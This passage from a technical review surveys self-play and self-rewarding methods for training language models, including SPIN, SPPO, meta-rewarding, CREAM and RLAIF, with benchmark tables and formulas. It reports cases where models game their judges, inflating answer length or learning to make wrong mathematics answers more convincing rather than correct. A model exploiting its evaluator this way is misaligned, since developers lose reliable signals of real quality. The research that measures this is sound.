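In these experiments, SPIN evidently kept improving the model after more SFT on the same answers had stopped helping. One more epoch of SFT (one more pass through UltraChat200k) lowered the checkpoint's average to 57.23. When the original Mistral model was trained on the dataset for three epochs, the last two added less than one point. One plausible reason is that SFT only raises the probability of the reference answer, while SPIN also lowers the probability of the model's current answer, so the training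 concentrates on the differences between the two.

The comparison with DPO drew the most attention. Hugging Face had used DPO to train the same checkpoint on about 62,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4, and the resulting model averaged 61.31. SPIN passed that score in its second round. Both methods relied on stronger models, since SPIN used 50,000 full answers from ChatGPT, although the paper presents the result as self-play beating a method that needs extra data from GPT-4. The comparison is further complicated because GPT-4, which scored the preference pairs, is a better model than ChatGPT, which wrote the answers. GPT-4's scores were also still useful after SPIN. When the researchers applied DPO after the fourth round, the average rose again, to 64.05.

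In these experiments, SPIN got more out of a fixed dataset without new labels, which is useful to a developer who has a good set of answers but no budget for preference labels. The researchers say that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and suggest a moving target as future work. They describe the ceiling as a human one, but with UltraChat as the target, the model was learning to answer like ChatGPT.

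### Re-runs and other reference answers

Later experiments weaken the case that SPIN beats ordinary fine-tuning. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SPIN from the same checkpoint, also with 50,000 UltraChat answers, and averaged the scores on ten tests. SPIN raised the average from 38.56 to 41.14 after three rounds, but the average fell to 40.62 after the fifth. SFT reached 40.65 on the same 50,000 answers, about half a point below SPIN's best round, and 42.01 on the full 200,000.

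In this re-run, plain SFT raised the GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25, whereas in the original paper another epoch of SFT had slightly lowered it. Differences in the training settings are the most likely explanation, and they suggest that the original comparison put SFT at a disadvantage.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also explain why SPIN's progress can stall or reverse. As the opponent improves, its answers come to resemble the references. If the two are identical, the terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is the same whatever the model does and can't guide training. Their version adds an answer from the first model to each pair and trains the current model to prefer its recent answers to those old ones. They also drop the frozen model from the loss. The average rose to 43.47 after five rounds, still with UltraChat answers as the target.

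Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, tested SPIN on Mistral-7B and on two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. They used 50,000 UltraChat examples and four multiple-choice tests. After three rounds, SPIN's average across the tests was within 0.2 points of SFT's for all three models. Such tests may miss improvements in how a model writes, but these results give little sign that SPIN turns weak models into strong ones.

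All of these runs kept ChatGPT's answers. To find out whether SPIN needs a stronger model, one would want to keep the model and the prompts and change only who wrote the references. The closest thing is a set of experiments by Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*. They used SPIN as a baseline on several kinds of data:

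| Task | Trained model | SFT | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, with UltraChat answers | Mistral-7B | 8.03% | 9.15%, then 8.50% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, with human-written references | Pythia-1B | 27.03% | 21.07% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral-7B | 56.76% | 46.31% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | Mistral-7B | 13.11% | 6.85% |

The first row shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after one and two rounds, the second shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summary to the human one, and the others show accuracy. SPIN helped only with the ChatGPT-written answers. For the summaries, the researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ and reported the best, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ probably doesn't explain why SPIN didn't help there.

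These results don't establish that SPIN works only with a stronger model's answers. The summarising model was much smaller than the chat model, and short summaries are very different from long chat answers. In mathematics, SPIN may have the same problem as with spreadsheet formulas, because it treats the model's correct solution as the losing answer whenever the method differs from the reference. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that includes both human-written and ChatGPT references for SPIN, and SPIN failed on the human-written ones.

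A related method, *GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), has done better with human references. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to continue transcripts of real meetings, with what people actually said next as the reference. A language model wrote the accompanying questions. Like SPIN, GLARE compares the reference with the model's own attempts. It does this with a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model, which is repeatedly retrained as the main model changes. Human raters preferred GLARE's continuations to the SFT model's in 62% of comparisons for usefulness and 69% for human-likeness. GLARE also beat SPIN on both measures.

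So contrasting a model's output with human writing can improve on plain imitation without a stronger model to write the references, though SPIN alone was not enough here. The improved model was still well below its target, as raters preferred the real meeting to GLARE's version 72% of the time for usefulness and 83% for human-likeness.

### Self-play with an outside judge

Researchers also use the word "self-play" for methods in which the winning answer isn't fixed in advance. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a judge decides which ones win. Li, Zhang and colleagues call SPIN and its variants "self-play imitation" to distinguish them from these methods. The distinction is useful because self-play imitation needs outside reference answers, while the other methods can work without them but need outside verdicts on the model's answers.

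*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, the best-known example. Its judge is PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two answers to a prompt. In each round, the model being trained writes several answers, and PairRM estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less. The next round starts with the updated model. SPPO cannot determine which answers win without the judge, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, lists as an input to the algorithm alongside the starting model.

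In the original experiments, PairRM judged answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a general chat model seventeen times its size. PairRM could well be better at comparing answers, though, because it was trained only for that task. The SPPO paper treats PairRM's judgments as a simulation of human preferences. What Mistral learns from those judgments depends on the preference labels PairRM was trained on, and on whether people or a stronger model supplied them.

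A model trained this way also learns the judge's quirks. PairRM tends to favour long answers, and the SPPO researchers believe that IPO, a rival training method they tested, exploited this by producing longer answers. They also found that more rounds might not improve general ability and could even harm it. As a remedy, they suggest adding high-quality reference answers, which SPPO had done without. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), uses PairRM both to pick the winning and losing answers and to choose, based on a separate set of prompts, which checkpoint goes on to the next round.

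*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) defines winning more generally, to allow for preferences that no single score can represent. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method aims for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model whose answers no rival model can beat more than half the time. The theory assumes access to a function that gives the probability of one answer being preferred to another. In practice something has to serve as that function, and it can be a very capable model.

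*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a re-implementation, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its main judge. Three rounds of training raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.71% to 45.32%, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct from 6.77% to 18.44%. When open models from the trainees' own families replaced GPT-4o as the judge, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%, so a large part of the benefit didn't depend on GPT-4o. But a judge from the same family can still be larger or better trained than the model it judges.

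The procedure also includes a set of "gold" reference answers, and removing them from the full version lowered its results by 6 to 10 percentage points. So even with a judge picking the winners, the model gained a good deal from comparisons that included better answers than its own. These figures come from single runs, and GPT-4o both supplied the training verdicts and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

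## Self-rewarding language models: one model as writer and judge

Yuan and colleagues had the model being trained judge its own answers. SPIN needs no judge because it fixes the preferred answer in advance, while SPPO uses a separate model to choose it. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and then learns to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Because scoring an answer also requires following instructions, the researchers hoped that improving at either task would improve the other, and that each round would then produce better training data for the next.

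### The loop

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" starts from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 3,200 example answers from Open Assistant, all ranked highest by the dataset's volunteers, and 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a prompt, an answer and a scoring guide, followed by a brief justification and a score out of five.

Open Assistant has rankings but no written verdicts. To get some, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers alone and had it score other answers that volunteers had ranked. They kept the verdicts whose scores put the answers in the same order as the volunteers had. They also threw out some verdicts that gave a 4, the most common score, so that the scores would vary more. This step used no stronger model, but it depended on human rankings.

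After this seed tuning, each round has five steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B writes new prompts in the style of Self-Instruct.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores each answer three times, and the researchers average the scores because its verdicts vary.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
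5. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

If four answers have average scores of 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3, the model learns to prefer the first to the last, and the middle two go unused. The researchers ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

The scoring guide strongly affected how well the model judged answers. The researchers used an additive guide, which awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They also tried the guide from Li and colleagues' work on web answers, which describes five levels of quality and asks the model to choose one. The version trained only on example answers put pairs in the human order 65.1% of the time with the additive guide and 26.6% with the other. No later training step improved the judge as much as switching to the additive guide, which people had written and tested against human rankings.

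### Results on the 70B model

| | After seed tuning | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
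| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

The final model's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2, Gemini Pro and one version of GPT-4. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 compared the final model with the version trained only on the 3,200 answers. The final model won 62.5% of these comparisons, lost 9.8% and tied the rest.

Mathematics and reasoning improved little, with no gain on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Scores on several older benchmarks fell slightly, which they suggest is because their prompts had little to do with those tests. Some of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, also score the probabilities the model gives to fixed options, which may not reflect how well it writes answers.

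Because GPT-4 scored the main results, the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves. Three people judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. Later rounds had a larger lead over the version trained only on example answers, which matched GPT-4's evaluation. This is some evidence that the gains were not specific to GPT-4's scoring, though the judges had built the model themselves.

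### What happened when they removed support

| Support | Source | Test without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 example answers | Volunteers | None |
| 1,630 judging examples | The model's own verdicts, selected using volunteers' rankings | Two rounds of training |
| New prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 30 trials of prompt writing, with no training |
| Choice of checkpoint | Claude 2 | None |

The researchers dropped the judging examples in one series of runs. The model then sometimes ignored the scoring format, and the scores it did give were usually 4s. Equal scores produce no pairs, so the same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The model still improved in both rounds, but it ended far behind the main version.

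So self-rewarding worked to some extent without any special training for the judge. It is harder to tell how much the judge's skill matters, because dropping the examples also cut the number of pairs by 86% in the first round and 94% in the second. A run with enough extra prompts to restore the number of pairs would have separated the effect of worse verdicts from the effect of fewer pairs.

Another experiment still used the model as judge but left the losing answers out of training. The researchers took 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks and added them to the ordinary fine-tuning data. The resulting model was no better than the version trained only on human-written answers, winning 29% of comparisons against it and losing 30%. As with SPIN, the model seems to have needed losing answers as well as winning ones.

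Llama 2-Chat's prompts, which the researchers used to save time, look easier to replace. Given human-written prompts as examples, the model being trained wrote a new one in all 30 trials, both after seed tuning and after each round of training. After the rounds of training, it tended to go on and answer its own prompt, so its output would need some cleaning up. The researchers didn't train on the model's own prompts, so the trials show only that it could write them.

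Llama 2-Chat was a slightly stronger teacher at first. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 13.9%, while the self-rewarding model scored 9.9% after seed tuning and 15.4% after one round. Llama 2-Chat is the same base model, tuned by Meta with more than a million annotations.

Claude 2 scored 17.2%, which kept it ahead of the model until the last round. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers. A stronger model therefore helped determine when each round stopped. Answers got longer throughout, and without this outside check, training might have gone on too long.

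### How much the judge improved by itself

Part of the appeal of self-rewarding is that the judge gets better along with the writer. To test this, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the judge put two answers in the same order as human volunteers, using rankings they had kept out of training:

| Training so far | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 65.1% | 0.253 |
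| Example answers and judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Agreement rose by 16.6 percentage points in total. Of these, 13.6 came from the examples selected with human rankings and 3.0 from the two self-rewarding rounds. The test covered only about 190 prompts, so some of the 3.0-point rise may be due to chance.

The self-rewarding rounds look better in the other column, which shows Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.026 with the judging examples and by 0.070 over the two rounds. Ties may explain why the two columns differ. If the judge gives two answers the same score, it cannot match the human order, and the judging examples probably taught it to give more varied scores. Fewer ties could raise agreement on pairs a lot without making the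 judge much better at recognising quality.

The judge did not get worse, even though the two rounds contained no judging examples. The researchers think the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general. Still, a rise of three points is small compared with the doubling of the win rate.

### Longer answers

The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. The researchers noted that this might have affected their results, and Dubois and colleagues did not publish their length correction until a few months later. The scoring guide may have encouraged long answers, since it gives the fourth point for addressing the question comprehensively.

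Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the method on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and reported both kinds of win rate:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
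| Average length, in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The plain win rate rose steadily, gaining 12 points in total, much as it had for Llama 2 70B. After adjusting for answer length, the total gain was half a point. The adjusted win rate rose by about three points in the first round, then lost most of that gain over the next two as the answers kept getting longer.

For this run, Zhou, Guo and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to write the examples that trained the model to judge, and kept those that agreed with existing preference labels. Training on a stronger model's examples evidently did not prevent the problem.

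*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Four rounds of plain self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 25.5% to 35.5%. The average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters, so length can't explain the gain.

The researchers had added a rule to keep answers short. It treats all answers scoring near the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. The loser is the longest answer scoring near the bottom. For example, if the best answer scores 5, the worst scores 3, and the rule's strength is 0.4, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 4.2 and the loser is the longest scoring at most 3.8.

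For the plain self-rewarding runs, however, they applied this rule only in the last round. In the first round, they only excluded pairs whose winning answer was over 2,500 characters long. The model's answers hardly grew, even with so little control on length. One likely reason is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote about 1,900 characters per answer, whereas Llama 2 70B began at 1,092 and had more to gain from longer answers. The Llama-3 run also averaged eleven scores per answer instead of three, which would make the judge's preferences less noisy.

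Their tests of the rule show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the last round, training without the rule raised the plain win rate from 34.6% to 36.1% but slightly lowered the length-controlled one. With the rule at a strength of 0.3, the plain win rate fell to 32.0% but the length-controlled rate rose by a point. A developer who looked only at plain win rates would have wrongly concluded that the rule made the model worse.

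Longer answers probably account for much of the original gain on Llama 2 70B, though perhaps not all of it, given the result on Llama-3. The researchers' blind comparisons don't settle this, because people can also favour longer answers.

### Four attempts at a better judge

Most later work keeps the loop and tries to make the model's verdicts more reliable. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the model grade its own verdicts as well as its answers. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces written verdicts with the model's own probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues combine the two kinds of judgment and train the model to make them agree. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge solutions one step at a time.

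| | Starting checkpoint | Source of judge training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The human-ranked examples of Yuan and colleagues | Length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama-2 and Llama-3, about 7B | None | Average of five tests from 49.4 to 50.5 (Llama-2) and from 80.2 to 83.4 (Llama-3) |
| Zhou, Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B, tuned on LIMA and Alpaca examples | Preference pairs from Open Assistant | Length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% |
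| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | Verdicts written by OpenAI's o1 | Average of six mathematics tests from 51.3 to 55.7 (7B) and from 55.9 to 60.6 (72B) |

### Grading the verdicts

In Meta-Rewarding, the model writes seven answers to each prompt and eleven verdicts on each answer. It then compares pairs of verdicts on the answer whose scores vary most, to find which verdict applies the scoring guide best. DPO trains the model on its best and worst answers and its best and worst verdicts. The prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, as before.

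When verdicts were graded too, the length-controlled win rate reached 39.4% after four rounds, four points higher than with plain self-rewarding. Most of the total gain came from plain self-rewarding, which would have added ten points without the extra grading. Seed training on the judging examples contributed about 2.6 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the extra grading and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

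The same starting model reached 38.8% with SPPO, whose judge had been trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. Meta-Rewarding did about as well using the model as its own judge. When a 34-billion-parameter reward model replaced the model's own scores, the result after one round was 24.6%, against 27.9% with self-scoring, perhaps because the larger model favoured long answers. These results are good evidence that an instruction-tuned model can improve on open-ended questions without a stronger model's judgments, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's own instruction tuning.

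The judge improved only briefly. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% after the seed training, 66.6% after the second round and 63.0% at the end. The researchers suggest that the model's answers had by then become too different from the human-written ones in the test. Grading bias could also be a cause. When two verdicts gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% by the second. As it learned to give higher marks, the average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained only the writer in the last two rounds.

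The writer improved in every round anyway. Apparently a judge that agrees with people less than two thirds of the time can be useful if its mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction and there are thousands of pairs to average over.

### Judging by probability

Wang, He and colleagues found that their models, of about 7 billion parameters, were too weak to give useful written verdicts. Using these verdicts lowered performance from the first round. They instead used the score from the DPO formula, which measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. Any model trained from a known starting checkpoint can be used to compute this score, so it requires no judging examples or scoring guide. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) theoretically analyzes a related reward, the model's log-probability for its own answer.

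The risk is that the model just reinforces whatever it already favours. If two answers are equally good, a small accidental preference becomes a training label, and the next round amplifies it. CREAM tries to detect this by ranking five answers with the current model and again with the model from the round before. If the rankings disagree, it trains less confidently:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+), \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

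- $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that the current model ranks highest and lowest, and $\succ$ means "wins against".
- $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over all prompts. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- $C$ is the resulting weight on the model's own verdict.

For example, with $\tau = 0.84$, the model's verdict gets a weight of 0.92 and the opposite verdict 0.08. If the rankings were unrelated, both would get 0.5, and training would push the model towards having no preference between the two answers.

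The effect depended heavily on the starting model. Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's average on five tests from 49.4 to 40.1 in two rounds. CREAM prevented this collapse but gained only about one point. Llama-2 gained ten points when an outside reward model, helped by the tests' correct answers, picked the winners instead. Llama-3 started much stronger, scoring 78% on GSM8K against Llama-2's 24%. With Llama-3, CREAM reached 83.4, slightly above the 82.1 from outside rewards after the same number of rounds.

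No stronger model supplied verdicts or answers in these CREAM runs, but people supplied about 3,400 example answers and most of the prompts, which came from the training sets of the same five tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on familiar kinds of question.

CREAM made the rankings more stable. With plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, the last two models chose the same best and worst answers for 12% of prompts, compared with 5% by chance. With CREAM, they did so for 59%. But stable rankings can still be wrong, and even CREAM's judge picked the better answer at most about 70% of the time.

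Zhou, Guo and colleagues looked for disagreement within a single model. In plain self-rewarding on Mistral-7B, the model's written verdict and its DPO score picked different winners for about half of all pairs, as expected by chance. Their method trains the model to make the two agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they do. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for plain self-rewarding and 15.9% with an outside reward model. Answers again doubled in length, but this time the length-controlled win rate also rose.

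The starting checkpoint had still learned from a stronger model, since its fine-tuning data included 5,000 Alpaca examples with answers generated by text-davinci-003. The prompts in the loop also came from Alpaca. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the researchers did not train on Alpaca's answers, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. The judging examples for both models came from 500 Open Assistant preference pairs, each in four versions.

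### Mathematics

The original method brought little improvement in mathematics, where a fluent answer can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues have the model propose six versions of the next step in a solution and compare them two at a time. The best and worst steps form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best one.

The model learned to judge steps from about 4,200 examples that OpenAI's o1 wrote. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two steps and that matched those of a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model. They had trained the reward model on PRM800K, a collection of correctness labels for individual steps. They also had o1 divide nearly 29,000 existing solutions into steps for the seed training.

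With these examples, the 7B model's accuracy as a judge rose from 57.2% to 92.8%. After three self-rewarding rounds, it was 92.2%, so all of the judge's improvement came before the model began to reward itself. o1 also supplied the test verdicts, so this accuracy measures how closely the model matched its teacher.

The seed training also produced most of the 7B model's gain in mathematics, raising its average on six tests from 36.1 to 51.3. Self-rewarding then added 4.4 points to the 7B model's average and 4.7 to the 72B model's. Plain self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions, raised the 7B model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the 72B model's by 1.3.

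These averages give a lot of weight to two small competition tests, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. After the self-rewarding rounds, the 7B model solved two more AIME problems and four more AMC problems, which account for more than half of its average gain. Eight problems account for about four fifths of the 72B model's gain. On MATH, a much larger test, the 7B model gained 3.8 points and the 72B model gained 1.0. Judging by step may well be an improvement, but the evidence that self-rewarding itself made these models better at mathematics is weak.

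Such a loop can fail badly, as a recent experiment with no judge training shows. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, in a terse format that kept it from reasoning before answering. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the correct share stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before training.

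The wrong answers that the judge approved became shorter on average, so length did not cause the inflated approval rate. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the model's approval, the approval rate did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about three points, so the algorithm was not the cause either. The inflation was much smaller when the model could reason and already got most answers right, because training had fewer wrong answers to make more convincing.

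The best remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the writer's. It then accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This removes the need for an outside judge but gives the judge an advantage over the writer. As a judge, the model could solve about 93% of the problems the writer got wrong.

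## AI feedback from a model of the same size

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and judges the responses, so the judge changes as the model trains. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually keeps the judge fixed, so its standards neither drift nor improve. A fixed judge makes it easier to test how good a judge has to be, and whether one no larger than the model being trained is good enough.

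### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI came close to testing same-size feedback without a stronger teacher in 2022. Bai and colleagues trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters, and the judge for the largest one apparently had 52 billion too. In the main version, the judge was a pretrained model without instruction tuning. The researchers gave it two answers to a provocative prompt, a few worked examples and one of 16 principles, then recorded the probability it assigned to each answer being the less harmful one. In another version, the judge was an assistant already trained on human labels for helpfulness, and it reasoned before choosing.

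The method doesn't seem to have needed a stronger model, but it needed a great deal of human data. The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. Human feedback also shaped the answers used in the first stage of training, because an assistant trained on human helpfulness labels had written, criticised and revised them.

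Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison probably favoured the AI labels, because the raters were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, and the older human labels had likely rewarded evasion.

### Two ways to train on a judge's verdicts

Lee and colleagues tested smaller judges more directly. They always trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model. The judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L in their main experiments and PaLM 2 XS itself in others. All the judges had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning.

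Their standard method turns the judge's verdicts into a reward model:

1. The researchers take two answers to the same prompt from an existing preference dataset and ignore the human label.
2. The judge writes a short rationale comparing the answers. The researchers add it to the prompt and read off the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2".
3. They swap the order of the answers, repeat the process and average the two results.
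4. They train a reward model, also based on PaLM 2 XS, to reproduce the averaged probabilities.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it close to its starting checkpoint, which makes it harder to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

For one pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

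- $q$ is the averaged probability that answer 1 is better.
- $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers.

If $q$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.4, so an uncertain verdict produces only a small difference in reward. If the researchers had rounded 0.6 up to 1, the loss would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues also found that graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

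With this method, the reward model's scores may become unreliable as training goes on. The reward model learns from old answers, and the main model's new answers look less and less like them.

Direct RLAIF avoids this by having the judge score each new answer during training. The judge sees one answer and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10. The researchers take the probability of each possible score and compute the average:

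$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here $P(i \mid y, x)$ is the judge's probability of giving score $i$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. If the judge gives a 6 with probability 0.5, a 7 with probability 0.3 and an 8 with probability 0.2, the result is 6.7. The researchers rescale this number to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The method doesn't need a reward model or a dataset of answer pairs.

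### What human raters preferred

People ranked the answers, with three raters for each of about 2,000 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model to the SFT model it started from:

| Task | Source of feedback | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | Larger judge, reward model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Same-size judge, reward model | 68% | 59% |
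| Summaries | Same-size judge, direct scores | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue | Human labels | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Larger judge, reward model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Same checkpoint, direct scores | 66% | Not reported |

The win rate for summaries was 71% with the larger judge and 68% with a judge the same size as the trainee. If the two judges were equally useful, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). The larger judge may well have had a small advantage, but the experiment can't confirm it.

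The gap between the two judges disappears after correcting for length. The trained models wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters with the larger judge, compared with 132 for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does, and the win rate over the SFT model was then 59% with either judge. The correction removes about half of the lead over the SFT model, but some of that may be real improvement, since a longer summary can include an important detail that a shorter one leaves out.

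The 66% result in helpful dialogue has no length-adjusted version. Adjusting for length lowered the other two dialogue results by only two or three points, and a similar drop here would still leave a clear gain. But direct scoring may have lengthened the answers more than the other methods did, so the drop could be larger.

On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved results after the researchers corrected for length. The baseline was also an ordinary SFT model, and a model trained on a stronger model's answers might have been harder to beat.

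### A judge that often disagrees with people

PaLM 2 XS was a poor judge of summaries. It agreed with human labels on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for the mid-sized PaLM 2 S and 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree with each other on about 73–77% of pairs from this dataset. The test included only pairs on which the human labellers were confident, which made it fairly easy.

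Much of the trouble came from the order of the answers. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. In those cases, PaLM 2 XS nearly always chose the second position.

Averaging the two orders removes much of this bias. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.3 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for A. Direct scoring avoids this bias because the judge sees only one answer at a time, which may partly explain why it worked better. Raters preferred the directly scored model's summaries over those of the model trained with a reward model and the same judge 60% of the time, and 56% of the time at equal length.

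### How weak labels can train a good model

A reward model has to learn patterns from the judge's tens of thousands of verdicts, because memorising them wouldn't help it score new answers. One such pattern is that a good summary mentions the question the writer was asking. If the judge's mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out across the many pairs that show the same pattern.

Suppose a reliable judge would prefer answer 1 with probability $p$, and a weaker judge reverses that verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The weaker judge then prefers answer 1 with probability

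$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde{p}$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. If the human labels are correct and all of PaLM 2 XS's mistakes are random, $\varepsilon$ is 0.373, and a 90% preference shrinks to about 60%. With 101 independent verdicts on the same pattern, each correct with probability 0.627, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

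Experiments with deliberately reversed labels broadly support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four preference datasets after reversing 30% of the labels at random. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The paper describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but a drop to 79% is a clear effect. It also found that the noise mostly made the models less confident, pushing their predicted preferences towards 50% rather than reversing them.

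*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline. A reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on a benchmark of answer pairs. The score fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, to 75.7% with half replaced, and to 72.2% with three quarters replaced. With all the labels random, it was 53.2%, close to guessing.

The same principle applies when a judge scores answers directly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge approves or rejects each one. In their simplest case, the probability $p$ of writing a bad answer changes at the rate

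$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{d(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

- $J$ is the share of good answers the judge approves minus the share of bad answers it approves.
- $d(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards.
- $\eta$ is the learning rate.

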